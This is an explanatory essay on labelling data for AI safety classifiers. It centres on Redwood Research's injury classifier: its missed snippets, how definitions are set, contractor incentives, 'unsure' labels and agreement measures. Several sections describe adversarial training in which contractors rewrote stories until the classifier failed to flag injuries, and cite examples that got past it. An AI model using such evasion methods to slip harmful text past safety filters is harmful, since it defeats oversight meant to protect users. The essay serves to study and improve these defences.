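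Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) extended the idea to crowd workers. They argue that comprehensive guidelines often take too much work to write, even for seemingly simple concepts, and that screening workers doesn't help when honest workers have interpreted an incomplete guideline differently. Their system, Revolt, uses disagreements between workers to find ambiguous items. The workers sort these into groups of related items, and the developer decides afterwards which groups belong in the category.

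In comparisons with ordinary crowd labelling, Revolt produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, but it cost more. Chang and colleagues argue that developers can recover some of this cost by reusing the groups to redraw the boundary without collecting new data. A version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they didn't. This approach suits a safety project whose definition is likely to change, but like an audit of disagreements, it misses items that everyone misjudges.

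Labellers' thresholds can also shift with what they have recently seen. Levari (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change*, reported seven studies in which people made a long series of judgements, such as whether a dot was blue or a research proposal was ethical. Partway through, the researchers changed how common the target was. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue.

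The same thing could happen with injuries, which were about four times as common in Redwood's initial training set as in its test set. A labeller who moved from the training set to the test set might have started counting milder injuries without noticing. Developers can detect such a shift by mixing the same few gold items into each week's work and checking whether the answers change.

### The four snippets that the classifiers missed

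Ziegler and colleagues tested a baseline classifier and three others, each trained on more kinds of adversarial examples than the one before. Between them, the classifiers missed only four of the test snippets that labellers had called injurious. The researchers then judged those four snippets themselves.

They called one of the four clearly injurious. In the prompt, a woman says that she won't die forgotten. In the completion, she sighs and adds, "Not like Alex." The natural reading is that Alex died and people forgot him. Death counts as an injury under the definition, and the prompt hadn't mentioned Alex, so the completion counts as injurious. Every classifier except the final one missed it.

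In another snippet, set after a fight, the prompt mentions a cut on someone's arm that will need stitches and also refers to a detox. The completion suggests that somebody will have to stay for a couple of nights. Since the wound was already in the prompt, the completion counts only if it shows that the wound was worse than expected. A cut that needs stitches doesn't usually require someone to stay for two nights, so a reader might infer a more serious injury, but the speaker could be thinking of the detox. The researchers said that the injurious reading was arguably the most natural, but that others were plausible. Only one classifier missed it.

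The researchers were similarly unsure about Logan, who "didn't look so good" but may only have been drunk. Only the final classifier missed this remark.

All four classifiers missed the mention of a past life in "You're better off just remembering your past life in this life." The researchers judged this sentence "technically injurious", but that is open to challenge because their own definition relies on the most natural interpretation, and many readers would finish the sentence without thinking of a death.

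Three of the four snippets (Alex, Logan and the past life) refer to harm from before the scene. Redwood's timing rule sets no earliest date, so even a death from centuries ago can count. If the project had labelled past and present harm separately, as Byun and colleagues did, it could have reported that almost none of its recorded misses involved anyone getting hurt during the scene.

The researchers who judged these snippets had built the classifiers and knew the classifiers had missed them, so they had an interest in finding the snippets ambiguous. Still, they printed the snippets in full, so readers can check the judgements, and they kept the doubtful ones in the count.

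### Test on a narrow definition, train on a wider one

Ziegler thought the project had used one definition for both training and testing. He told Filan that the instructions counted ambiguous snippets as injuries, which made sense for training but meant that the classifier also had to get very difficult borderline cases right in testing. He wished the team had tested against a strict definition covering a specific set of failures, and trained against a wider definition that included it.

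Items that fall between the two definitions provide a safety margin. For the household chatbot, the narrow definition might cover advice that could kill someone or put them in hospital, while the wide one covers anything that could send them to a doctor. A reply about oven cleaner that doesn't mention gloves would fall in between. The company would train its classifier to flag this reply, but if the classifier missed it, the worst result would be a sore hand. A classifier that has learned to flag most such replies should be less likely to miss the dangerous ones.

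If the injury project had narrowed only the definition used for testing, its measured false positive rate would have risen slightly. Suppose half of its 2,447 injurious snippets fell outside the narrower definition. The classifier flagged nearly all of them, so they would count as false positives, and the final classifier's false positive rate would rise from 24.5% to about 25.4%. The increase is small because injurious snippets were rare. But the test set would contain fewer positive examples, making a low false negative rate harder to establish.

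Widening the training definition could have a much larger downside, because the classifier learns to reject more ordinary text. The injury classifiers already rejected 50% to 60% of the generator's proposed completions. For some prompts, a classifier rejected every completion, including one that ended with a character saying, "He died in my arms." Ziegler and colleagues don't separate how many of these rejections came from the broad definition and how many from the very strict threshold.

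The classifiers also raised false alarms on text that the written definition excludes. For example, all four flagged a harmless snippet in which a character said that a cut mentioned in the prompt didn't hurt, and another that said a woman "could have been killed". Such false alarms do little harm in fiction, but a mental health chatbot that treated every mention of death as an emergency would annoy and perhaps frighten people who were talking about a grandparent's death.

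A narrow definition can also leave out serious harm. Redwood Research suggested counting only injuries that the completion describes vividly. Its reason, which differs from Ziegler's argument about margins, was that a weak model would then rarely fail by accident, and failures would come from models capable of describing an injury. This rule would exclude all four missed snippets, but it would also exclude the gunshot that "had the effect that you'd expect", even though a man has been shot. How vividly a text describes an injury has little to do with how bad the injury is. For a real safety system, it would be better to narrow the definition by severity and still count serious harm that any careful reader would infer.

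Developers should fix the narrow definition before they see the test results. Otherwise they can improve a classifier's record without changing the classifier, by deciding that its misses were not harmful after all, which would have been easy here with only four misses.

A wide definition also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch the core cases. Redwood's definition was broad enough to include a hint about a past life, but the final classifier let through the passage about the man whose eyes explode. Filan suggested that the project had covered the safety margin but not the core failure, and Ziegler agreed that this was one way to think about it. The margin helps with items close to the boundary. To catch harm that is obvious to people but unfamiliar to the classifier, developers need severe examples in the training data, and the injury project had few of those among its adversarial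 examples.

Labellers could support both definitions with a single answer if they chose between serious harm, minor or arguable harm, and no harm. The developers would count only serious harm as a yes when testing, but would also count minor or arguable harm when training. They could also move the boundary later, much as Revolt's users can regroup their items.

### Why paying for mistakes produced borderline items

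Redwood's contractors used a rewriting tool that showed the classifier's score, and they could not submit a snippet until that score fell below 5%. The tool's instructions said that the writer's own label for the snippet "should still clearly be a Yes", but the contractors got no reward for making an injury unmistakable.

A contractor therefore had one numerical target and another that depended on their own judgement. A trained classifier recognises plain injuries best, so a contractor who wants to finish the task has a reason to make the injury less plain. The easiest snippet to submit will often be one that barely meets the definition. A typical submission only hinted that a character had cut somebody's throat the day before. Redwood Research accepted responsibility for this, writing that "we can't blame the contractors".

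Labellers often disagreed with the contractors who wrote the adversarial examples. The contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, but labellers called just 46% of the handwritten examples in the training data injurious. For examples written with the rewriting tool, the figure was 62% in the paper and 79% in Redwood's later account. In the adversarial test set it was 84%, but labellers there had no "Unsure" option, which the researchers say led them to label some fairly borderline snippets "Yes".

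The snippets also seemed to become milder as the classifiers improved. One researcher rated ten snippets written against each classifier from 1 to 10, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The ratings combined the severity of the injury with its likelihood. The worst snippet in the baseline's sample involved the loss of a character's only remaining hand, while the worst in the final classifier's sample merely implied that someone's father had died.

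Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign of increased robustness. The incentive could also explain it, since contractors who found severe examples harder to get through could submit mild ones and still complete the task. The later passage about the exploding eyes supports this explanation because it shows that severe failures still existed. A sample of forty snippets with one rater can't show how much each contributed.

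Borderline examples can teach a classifier where the edge of a wide definition lies, but they are a poor test of whether it misses the harms that the developers fear most. Redwood proposed fixing this by rewarding contractors for making the injury as egregious as possible and giving them better tools for doing so. Developers could implement the reward by having a separate labeller rate the severity of each submission and paying more for those that meet the narrow definition.

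Severe examples would probably take longer to find. A member of the research team spent about 50% longer on the exploding-eyes example than contractors spent on an average example, and most of the contractors' examples were mild. Paying the same rate for severe and mild examples would lead contractors to go back to writing borderline ones.

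## Should labellers be allowed to answer "unsure"?

The injury project's labellers could answer "Unsure" instead of yes or no, and other safety datasets have similar answers, such as "Needs Caution" or "Sensitive". A third answer lets labellers say when they can't decide. But a filter still has to block each item or let it through, so the developers must later decide whether each "unsure" counts as a yes or a no. They can only do that sensibly if they know why the labeller chose it.

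### What an "unsure" can mean

Labellers choose "unsure" for at least four reasons, and each needs a different response. The examples in this table are illustrative and use the household chatbot.

| Reason | Example | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The text is ambiguous | A user asks about a fan and a charcoal heater, and the reply says to leave it on overnight | Look for more context, or apply a default |
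| The rule is silent | The advice is safe for most people but dangerous for someone with asthma | Make a ruling and add it to the guide |
| The labeller hasn't understood | The reply uses an electrician's term that the labeller doesn't know | Ask someone who knows the term |
| The labeller doesn't want to make the effort | The reply is 600 words long and the labeller has read two lines | Get another label and check the labeller's other work |

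If there is only one "unsure" button, all four labellers' answers look the same in the data, so the developers can't tell whether to rewrite the guide, hire an electrician or dismiss a labeller.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) included an option of this kind, "Needs Caution", in *AEGIS2.0*. NVIDIA's dataset for training safety filters contains 34,248 requests to chatbots, about half of them with replies. The instructions told annotators to choose "Needs Caution" if they weren't sure whether a text was toxic, were confused about which label applied, or didn't have enough context. The researchers also wanted the category to cover grey areas such as dark humour, which a gaming company might tolerate and a business might not. An annotator may understand a dark joke but not know which company will use the filter.

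The same dataset shows how useful a required reason can be. Annotators who thought a text was harmful but couldn't find a category for it chose "Other". They then had to pick from a further list or describe the harm in their own words, and explain their choice. The researchers used these answers to create nine new categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation.

To see whether the new categories helped, they trained one model with the longer list in its instructions and another with only the original list. They compared the models by F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. The longer list raised the average F1 over four tests from 0.787 to 0.803, but lowered the score on one of them. The annotators' instructions didn't ask them to explain why they chose "Needs Caution", so any gaps in the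 guide that led them to choose it were much harder to find.

Developers can also separate the reasons for answering "unsure" by asking more than one question. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a large and varied group of people to rate the safety of chatbot conversations. Raters first said whether the conversation was in English, whether it was comprehensible, and whether they knew the topic. They then answered the safety questions, each of which had its own "Unsure" option. Raters who couldn't follow a conversation could therefore report that before judging its safety.

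*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, gave annotators an "Incomprehensible" label for text that made no sense, such as a garbled request mentioning a language called "Thaimese". It had a separate "Sensitive" label for content that might conflict with some people in the country without hurting anyone.

In their work on requests with images, He and colleagues distinguished a known danger from a missing fact. If a photograph shows a fire and the user asks for the elevator, the filter should warn them. If the user needs a fire extinguisher but its label is illegible in the photograph, somebody has to find out what type it is before recommending it. Labellers chose "warn" when help was allowed but needed a warning or restriction, and "review" when a missing fact determined whether the main help was allowed. They agreed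 on the choice between these two 91.0% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.817), which is higher than their agreement across all four actions. So people can tell the two kinds of case apart fairly reliably, at least after someone has defined them separately.

### Turning "unsure" into yes or no

Ziegler and colleagues counted "Unsure" as injurious in training because they wanted a conservative classifier. When labels tied, they ranked "Unsure" above "No" but below "Yes".

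AEGIS2.0, by contrast, counted "Needs Caution" as safe in all its reported experiments and left the stricter option, counting it as unsafe, for future work. "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 items that people labelled (13%), and counting those items as unsafe would raise the unsafe share of the human-labelled data from 52% to 65%. They make up more than a quarter of the human-labelled items counted as safe, even though annotators had declined to call them safe.

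An earlier paper, *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), compared the two mappings by training two versions of Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, on 11,000 examples. One version counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe and the other as safe. The table gives their F1 scores and their AUPRC, which measures how well a model's scores rank harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds.

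| Test set | F1, caution as unsafe | F1, caution as safe | AUPRC, caution as unsafe | AUPRC, caution as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| AEGIS's own test set | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The F1 scores differ by up to 0.09, but the AUPRC scores are nearly identical. The mapping seems to have changed how readily the model flagged items, but not how well it distinguished harmful items from harmless ones. If so, the developers could have achieved much the same effect by training one model and adjusting its threshold.

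The F1 scores also don't show which mapping is better, since the strict version scored higher on the home test set but lower on the other two. The home result depends partly on how the 148 ambiguous items among the 1,199 were counted. If they counted as unsafe, the lenient model was marked wrong for answering as it was trained to. On a separate set of 100 prompts about serious dangers, the strict version caught all of them and the lenient version caught 98.

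Tasawong and colleagues used both mappings at once. They counted a sensitive request as safe, because the chatbot can still answer it carefully, and a sensitive reply as harmful, because the reply may contain something risky. This is a reasonable policy for a filter, but it strongly affects what the benchmark measures. In the part of the dataset where annotators judged generated content about local taboos, about 85% of the replies that counted as harmful were labelled "Sensitive". By the benchmark's own definition, sensitive content doesn't hurt anyone. A filter's score on these replies therefore mostly reflects how it handles offence and disagreement, and a filter that caught every seriously harmful reply could still score badly.

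Four annotators judged each of these items, and "Sensitive" was also the default label when there was no clear majority. The label therefore covers both items that most annotators thought would upset some people and items that some called safe and others called harmful, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family.

Tasawong and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on "Sensitive" than on the other labels, and less on replies than on requests. But some of the low agreement on "Sensitive" results from how the label was assigned, since an item could get it because annotators disagreed. To learn whether people can recognise sensitive content, the researchers would need to look separately at the items that a majority of annotators labelled "Sensitive".

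Aroyo and colleagues kept "unsure" as a separate result. In the smaller of their two datasets, each rater answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations. The researchers counted a rater's overall judgement of a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "Yes" to any question, and as unsure if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure". After removing unreliable raters, they had 36,400 overall judgements, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

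This 6% isn't the rate at which people chose "Unsure", because each rater's answers are combined into one label. A set of answers with five "Unsure" and one "Yes" is labelled unsafe, while a set with fifteen "No" and one "Unsure" is labelled unsure. The dataset includes the separate answers, so other researchers can combine them differently.

Medical researchers have tested more ways of training on uncertain labels. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (*CheXpert*, 2019) used a program to extract labels from radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. The program marked a finding as uncertain when the radiologist had hedged. The researchers then trained models using five ways of handling the uncertain labels: ignoring them, counting them as negative, counting them as positive, replacing them with a model's own predictions, and treating them as a third class.

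No method of handling uncertain cases was best for every finding. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting them as positive worked better than counting them as negative. For an enlarged heart, treating them as a third class worked better than ignoring them. A radiologist hedging in a report is different from a crowd worker choosing "unsure", but safety developers should probably still test how to count "unsure" separately for each kind of harm, since it may usually turn out to mean yes for threats and no for dark jokes.

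### How likely must harm be before an item counts as harmful?

The right mapping depends on the probability p that the item is harmful, and on how bad a false alarm (C_FP) and a miss (C_FN) would be.

Flagging the item is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the average cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the average cost of passing is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

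p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. An item with a 6% chance of being harmful should count as harmful, even though it is very likely fine. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a platform thinks that suspending an innocent user is four times as bad as missing an abusive post, the threshold is 80%.

To use this rule, developers need to estimate p for their "unsure" items rather than assume it is 50%. They could take a random sample of 200, ask trusted judges to settle them, and count how many are harmful. If 30 are harmful, p is about 15%, so at 20 to 1 the remaining "unsure" items should count as harmful. At the same ratio, AEGIS2.0's mapping to safe would be right only if fewer than about 183 of its 3,840 "Needs Caution" items were harmful. A company that cared less about misses could accept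 many more harmful items among them.

Labellers' reasons for answering "unsure" can change which items should be flagged. Suppose labellers didn't understand 120 of the 200 sampled items, of which two were harmful, and found the other 80 ambiguous, of which 28 were harmful. The overall rate of harm is still 15%, but it is under 2% in the first group and 35% in the second. At 20 to 1, the developers should therefore pass the first group and flag the second. With a single "unsure" button, they would flag both.

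The formula doesn't help when the rule doesn't cover the case. If nobody has decided whether advice that is dangerous only for people with asthma counts as harmful, there is no correct answer, so labellers can't estimate how likely "harmful" is to be correct. Those items should go to the people who write the guide.

Developers should also avoid allowing twice for misses being worse than false alarms. In the injury project, the researchers counted every "Unsure" as a full yes in training and then rejected any completion that scored above 0.18%. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would mean treating a miss as about 555 times as bad as a false alarm. The scores probably weren't accurate, partly because the training data contained repeated injurious snippets. The researchers chose the threshold by lowering it as far as they could without much reducing the quality of the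 stories, not by weighing misses against false alarms.

Training on the best estimate of how likely each item is to be harmful, and weighing how bad each kind of error is only when setting the threshold, would be cleaner. Developers could label an "unsure" item with a 15% chance of being harmful as 0.15 instead of 1. The classifier would then not learn to treat a doubtful remark like a stabbing, and the developers could still set a threshold strict enough to reject both.

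### The missing option in the injury test set

Labellers from Surge worked in Surge's own interface instead of on Redwood's page. Because of a miscommunication with the vendor, the people who labelled the ordinary test snippets could answer only "Yes" or "No". The researchers then removed "Unsure" from the adversarial test set, which contained 1,584 snippets that contractors had written to fool the classifiers, so that all the test data would have the same options.

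Ziegler and colleagues blame this for many of the borderline "Yes" answers in that set. In one of their examples, a man lies in bed with thick cords running between him and "the care mechanisms". A reader might infer that he is in hospital, but the text is very unclear. In another, a woman announces that she is pregnant and later texts that she has "lost it". The meaning is reasonably clear, but the core definition doesn't settle whether a miscarriage counts as an injury or a death. A labeller could reasonably have answered "Unsure" for either snippet.

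It's plausible that the missing "unsure" option produced some of these answers, but nobody labelled the same snippets with the option available. The nearest comparison is with the earlier snippets written with the same tool. Labellers called 62% of those in the training data injurious, compared with 84% in the test set.

Several other things had also changed, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from the missing option. Contractors writing for the test set had to get past a stricter threshold, about 0.2% instead of 5%, and they started from different snippets. Each test snippet also had more labellers than most training snippets did.

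The effect on the results also depends on how the researchers would have counted an "Unsure" in the test set. They only describe how they counted it for training, where they treated it as injurious. If they had also treated it as injurious in testing, forcing a labeller from "Unsure" to "Yes" would have made no difference, and forcing one to "No" would have lowered the number of injurious snippets. If they had instead dropped the unsure snippets, forcing labellers to choose would have raised that number.

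This matters for the finding that adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. The researchers calculated these times by dividing the total time spent rewriting by the number of successful snippets. The later snippets seemed milder, so labellers might have been unsure about more of them, for example 30% of the successes against the last classifier and 10% of those against the first. Excluding those snippets would raise the times from 13 and 26 minutes to about 14 and 37, a 2.6-fold increase. The accident may therefore have hidden part of the improvement, but these percentages are invented, and with the real ones it could have exaggerated the improvement instead.

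The accident created a mismatch between training and the ordinary test set. The classifier had learned to flag snippets that labellers were unsure about, but a test labeller with the same doubts might have answered "No", and a correct flag would then count as a false positive. Because the threshold was so strict, this probably explains only a small part of the 24.5% false positive rate.

A proper test would give a random half of the labellers the "unsure" option, have both halves label the same snippets, and compare their answers with those of a trusted panel. None of the safety projects described here did this.

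### Does the option encourage people to avoid thinking?

Survey researchers have tested a similar option, "no opinion". Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, if the question came later in the survey, or if they were putting little effort into their answers. Answers were no less consistent over time when the option was left out. The researchers concluded that offering it may not improve the data, and may lose real opinions that people would have reported with more thought.

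A serious argument against an "unsure" button is that a labeller who is paid per item and has reached the three-hundredth snippet has a strong incentive to press it, especially if nobody ever marks "unsure" as wrong.

But the comparison with surveys has limits. A survey respondent who is pushed for an opinion may discover that they have one, but a labeller can't work out by thinking harder whether "it" means the fan or the charcoal heater. If labellers have to choose, the developers get a guess that looks exactly like a considered answer and lose a sign that the guide or the item needs attention.

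Developers can also pay people in a way that makes honest skipping worthwhile. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2015) designed a bonus that depends on hidden gold items. Each correct answer to a gold item multiplies the bonus, each skipped item leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. If developers want people to answer only when they are at least 80% sure, a correct answer should multiply the bonus by 1/0.8, or 1.25. For a labeller who is 90% sure, answering multiplies the bonus by an average of 0.9 × 1.25, or about 1.13, so they should answer. For a labeller who is 70% sure, the average is about 0.88, so they should skip. In preliminary experiments with crowd workers, the scheme reduced errors without costing more.

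The scheme needs gold items with answers that nobody could reasonably dispute. If the staff's answer to a borderline snippet is debatable, a careful labeller could lose the whole bonus for a sensible reading. The scheme also gives labellers a reason to skip items when they are unsure, but it doesn't record why they skipped, so the developers would still have to ask.

Simpler checks can catch the least careful labellers. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from their smaller dataset for poor work, such as finishing too quickly or giving every conversation the same label. They measured speed by how often a rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, which was two minutes per conversation. These checks would catch a labeller who answered "unsure" to everything, but not one who did so only for long texts. Developers could find the latter by comparing how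 often each labeller chooses "unsure" on long and short items.

For most safety projects, it seems best to offer the option but make it slightly more work than an ordinary answer. A labeller who chooses "unsure" would pick one of the first three reasons in the table above, or write their own, and then say whether they lean towards yes or no. Few people will admit to the fourth reason, saving time, but having to answer two more questions removes most of that benefit. Asking which way labellers lean also gives the developers a yes or no for every item, so they can report a classifier's error rates both with and without the doubtful items.

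## How is agreement between labellers measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two labellers gave the same answer. In the injury project's ordinary test set, Ziegler and colleagues counted 391 disagreements among 100,033 snippets, which is 99.6% agreement. Raw agreement can be high even when labellers are careless, since two people who answered "No" to every snippet without reading it would have agreed on 100%.

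Almost all of the 99.6% agreement comes from snippets in which nobody gets hurt. The final labels marked only 2,447 snippets as injurious, and the first two labellers split on 391. Of the snippets that at least one of them called injurious, between 14% and 16% had split labels. The exact figure depends on how many of the 391 ended up as "No" after a third person settled them, as some probably did. The final classifier missed two snippets, far fewer than the 391 on which the labellers split.

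### Allowing for chance

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two labellers would reach by guessing, if each kept the same overall rate of "Yes" and "No" answers. The formula is:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the labellers' improvement on chance, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. Kappa is negative if the labellers agree less often than expected by chance.

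To find Pe, multiply the two labellers' "Yes" rates together, do the same with their "No" rates, and add the results. What follows is arithmetic on the paper's counts, not a result the paper reports, and it assumes that both labellers said "Yes" at the final rate of 2.4%:

Pe = 0.0245² + 0.9755² = 0.952

κ = (0.996 − 0.952) / (1 − 0.952) ≈ 0.92

Two people labelling at random at these rates would have agreed on 95.2% of the snippets, and the real labellers' agreement was about 92% of the way from that figure to 100%. The assumption about the "Yes" rate makes little difference to kappa, which stays between 0.91 and 0.93 whether all 391 splits ended as "Yes" or all ended as "No".

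Cohen's kappa is meant for the same two people labelling everything. Many projects instead have a pool of labellers who each see some of the items, and Krippendorff's alpha suits them better:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is how often two labels for the same item differ. De is how often two labels would differ if drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of item. In the injury test set, Do is 0.39% and De is about 4.8%, so alpha is also about 0.92. Alpha works with any number of labellers and with items that some of them skipped. It can also treat a small disagreement as less serious than a complete one, which helps when the answers have an order, such as a scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful".

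A third measure covers only the "Yes" answers. If both labellers said "Yes" to *a* items and split on *b* items, their agreement on "Yes" is:

2a / (2a + b)

Under the same assumption as before, both labellers said "Yes" to about 2,250 injury snippets. Those snippets account for about 4,500 of the 4,891 "Yes" labels, or 0.92 again. So if you pick a "Yes" label at random, there is a 92% chance that the other labeller also said "Yes". For "No" labels, the chance is 99.8%.

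Agreement on "Yes" is probably the easiest of these figures to explain to someone who relies on the dataset. Adding thousands of harmless items that both labellers get right raises raw agreement towards 100% but doesn't change agreement on "Yes". However, agreement on "Yes" doesn't correct for chance. Two people who each said "Yes" at random to 84% of items would score 0.84, so it's a poor guide when most items are harmful.

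A project can avoid choosing between these measures by publishing four counts: items both labellers called harmful, items both called harmless, items only the first called harmful, and items only the second called harmful. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they want.

### A mismatch in the adversarial figures

Labellers disagreed much more often about the snippets that contractors had written to fool the classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues report 351 disagreements, which they give as 10.2%. That percentage implies about 3,440 snippets, but the paper's table of datasets lists only 1,584 rewritten test snippets, and 351 is 22.2% of those. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also lists 1,584. The larger total may include snippets that the researchers later left out of the test set, but that is a guess.

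The disagreement rate is 26 times the 0.39% for ordinary snippets if 10.2% is right, and 57 times if 22.2% is. Kappa can't be calculated reliably, because it depends on both the rate of disagreement and the share of "Yes" answers. The table's 84% injurious rate applies to the 1,584 snippets and may not hold for the larger total.

### When kappa is zero and almost everyone agrees

Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored geospatial AI models on several attributes. On one attribute, they agreed about 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00.

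Kappa can be zero even when two labellers agree on almost every item. Suppose one labeller gave all 14 models the same score and the other gave that score to 13. Observed agreement is 13/14 and expected agreement is 1 × 13/14, which is the same number, so kappa's numerator, observed minus expected agreement, is zero. This happens whenever one labeller gives every item the same score and the other doesn't. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason.

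The geographic study also reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. If the scores had varied between models, complete agreement would have given a kappa of 1, so every score must have been the same. When all scores are the same, the formula divides zero by zero, and the reported 0.00 is only a convention.

Researchers call this pattern the kappa paradox, and often cite a 1990 paper on it by Feinstein and Cicchetti. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), raters scored the quality of legal issues extracted from court judgments. On one measure of quality, their scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. Most of the scores were the same, so two people guessing at random with the same mix of scores would have matched at least as often. In *Paved with True Intents*, two people checked 100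 machine-written descriptions of what users wanted. They agreed only slightly more often, 80% of the time, but kappa was much higher, at 0.597. That value implies chance agreement of about 50%, so they must have accepted and rejected descriptions in roughly equal numbers.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw in kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes both positions. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if people had assigned them randomly. A labeller who says "No" to 97% of items because 97% are harmless isn't guessing. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the items are alike.

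Gwet's own measure, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and stays high in these cases. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) drops the estimate. *RupeeBias* (2026) gives its formula as (k × Po − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question this is 2Po − 1, so PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale. In the injury test set it would be 0.992.

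For safety labels, Kraemer's side has the better case. Suppose two labellers each flag five of 1,000 replies as harmful, with no reply flagged by both. Their raw agreement is 99%, PABAK is 0.98 and AC1 is 0.99, but kappa is slightly below zero and their agreement on "Yes" is zero. A developer who saw only the first three figures would think the labels were excellent.

*Exposía* (2026) found a similar pattern in grades for students' research proposals. On some criteria, graders rarely gave the penalising score, and different groups gave it to different proposals, so alpha was zero or lower despite high raw agreement. The paper attributes such results partly to the rarity of the penalties, but also to unclear criteria and differences between the groups. A high AC1 could have hidden those problems.

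Alternatives to Cohen's kappa, such as PABAK, are more useful when the common answer is the one that matters. In *RupeeBias*, people checked whether translations into Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, were acceptable, and nearly all were. The paper reported PABAK and left out Cohen's kappa as uninformative. That's reasonable for showing that the translations are mostly fine, but less so for a harm detector, which is meant to find the exceptions.

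### Why there is no universal pass mark

Papers often interpret kappa using a scale by Landis and Koch. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) gives the scale as 0.01 to 0.20 for none to slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 for fair, 0.41 to 0.60 for moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 for substantial, and anything higher for almost perfect. These cut-offs are conventions, and the formula for kappa doesn't determine what value is high enough to train a classifier.

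The same labellers can also fall into different bands depending on how common harm is. In this calculated example, only the share of harmful items changes. Each labeller catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 96.4% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
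| 1% | 97.9% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Raw agreement rises as harm becomes rarer, while kappa falls from substantial to almost zero. The labellers are just as careful in the last row as in the first, so a low kappa doesn't prove that they are bad at the job. It does correctly indicate that the labels are bad, though. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 92% of the items each labeller flags are harmless, because there are so many harmless items to mislabel.

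This makes the injury project's 0.92 more impressive than it would be for a balanced dataset. If the labellers' mistakes were independent, the 391 splits would mean that each labeller wrongly flagged at most about one harmless snippet in 500.

The choice of measure can also change which Landis and Koch band the agreement falls into. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, four people labelled reviews according to whether the user needed something explained. They agreed 95% of the time on average. The paper uses the same bands for both kappa and AC1, and kappa was only moderate while AC1 was close to the raw percentage. It recommends always reporting kappa with raw agreement and a measure that resists the paradox of low kappa despite high raw agreement.

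### Hard items lower the score

Agreement depends on how difficult the items are, as well as on prevalence. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for whether a prompt is harmful, much lower than the figure for the injury test set. However, its researchers deliberately looked for difficult prompts. They trained three classifiers, averaged their scores, and kept prompts with an average score between 35% and 65% for the chance of being harmful. Elsewhere the paper describes the prompts as ones that a strong safety model had classified incorrectly. These selection rules differ, but both remove most of the easy items.

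The figure comes from 945 pairs of answers to 225 prompts, each labelled by at least two of the six student annotators. If every pair counts equally, a prompt that all six labelled counts 15 times as much as one that only two labelled, so a fairly small group of prompts could strongly affect the result.

Converting the ratings to yes-or-no answers also affects measured agreement. Annotators used a four-point scale, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring points. After conversion, "Uncertain Safe" and "Uncertain Harmful" counted as complete disagreement, while "Completely Safe" and "Uncertain Safe" counted as agreement, although both pairs were one step apart on the original scale. Alpha calculated on that scale would have weighted the two disagreements more evenly.

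Easy items can raise agreement scores considerably. Suppose two labellers agree on 80 of 100 hard prompts, and each calls half of them harmful. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.6. Now add 100 obvious prompts, half harmful and half harmless, that both labellers judge correctly. Raw agreement rises to 90% and kappa to 0.8, although the labellers are no better at judging the hard prompts.

Röttger and colleagues could fairly compare kappas under different instructions because all three of their groups labelled the same posts. A kappa of 0.55 for borderline prompts and one of 0.92 for ordinary stories come from different material, so the gap between them is very weak evidence about which project had better labellers or a clearer definition.

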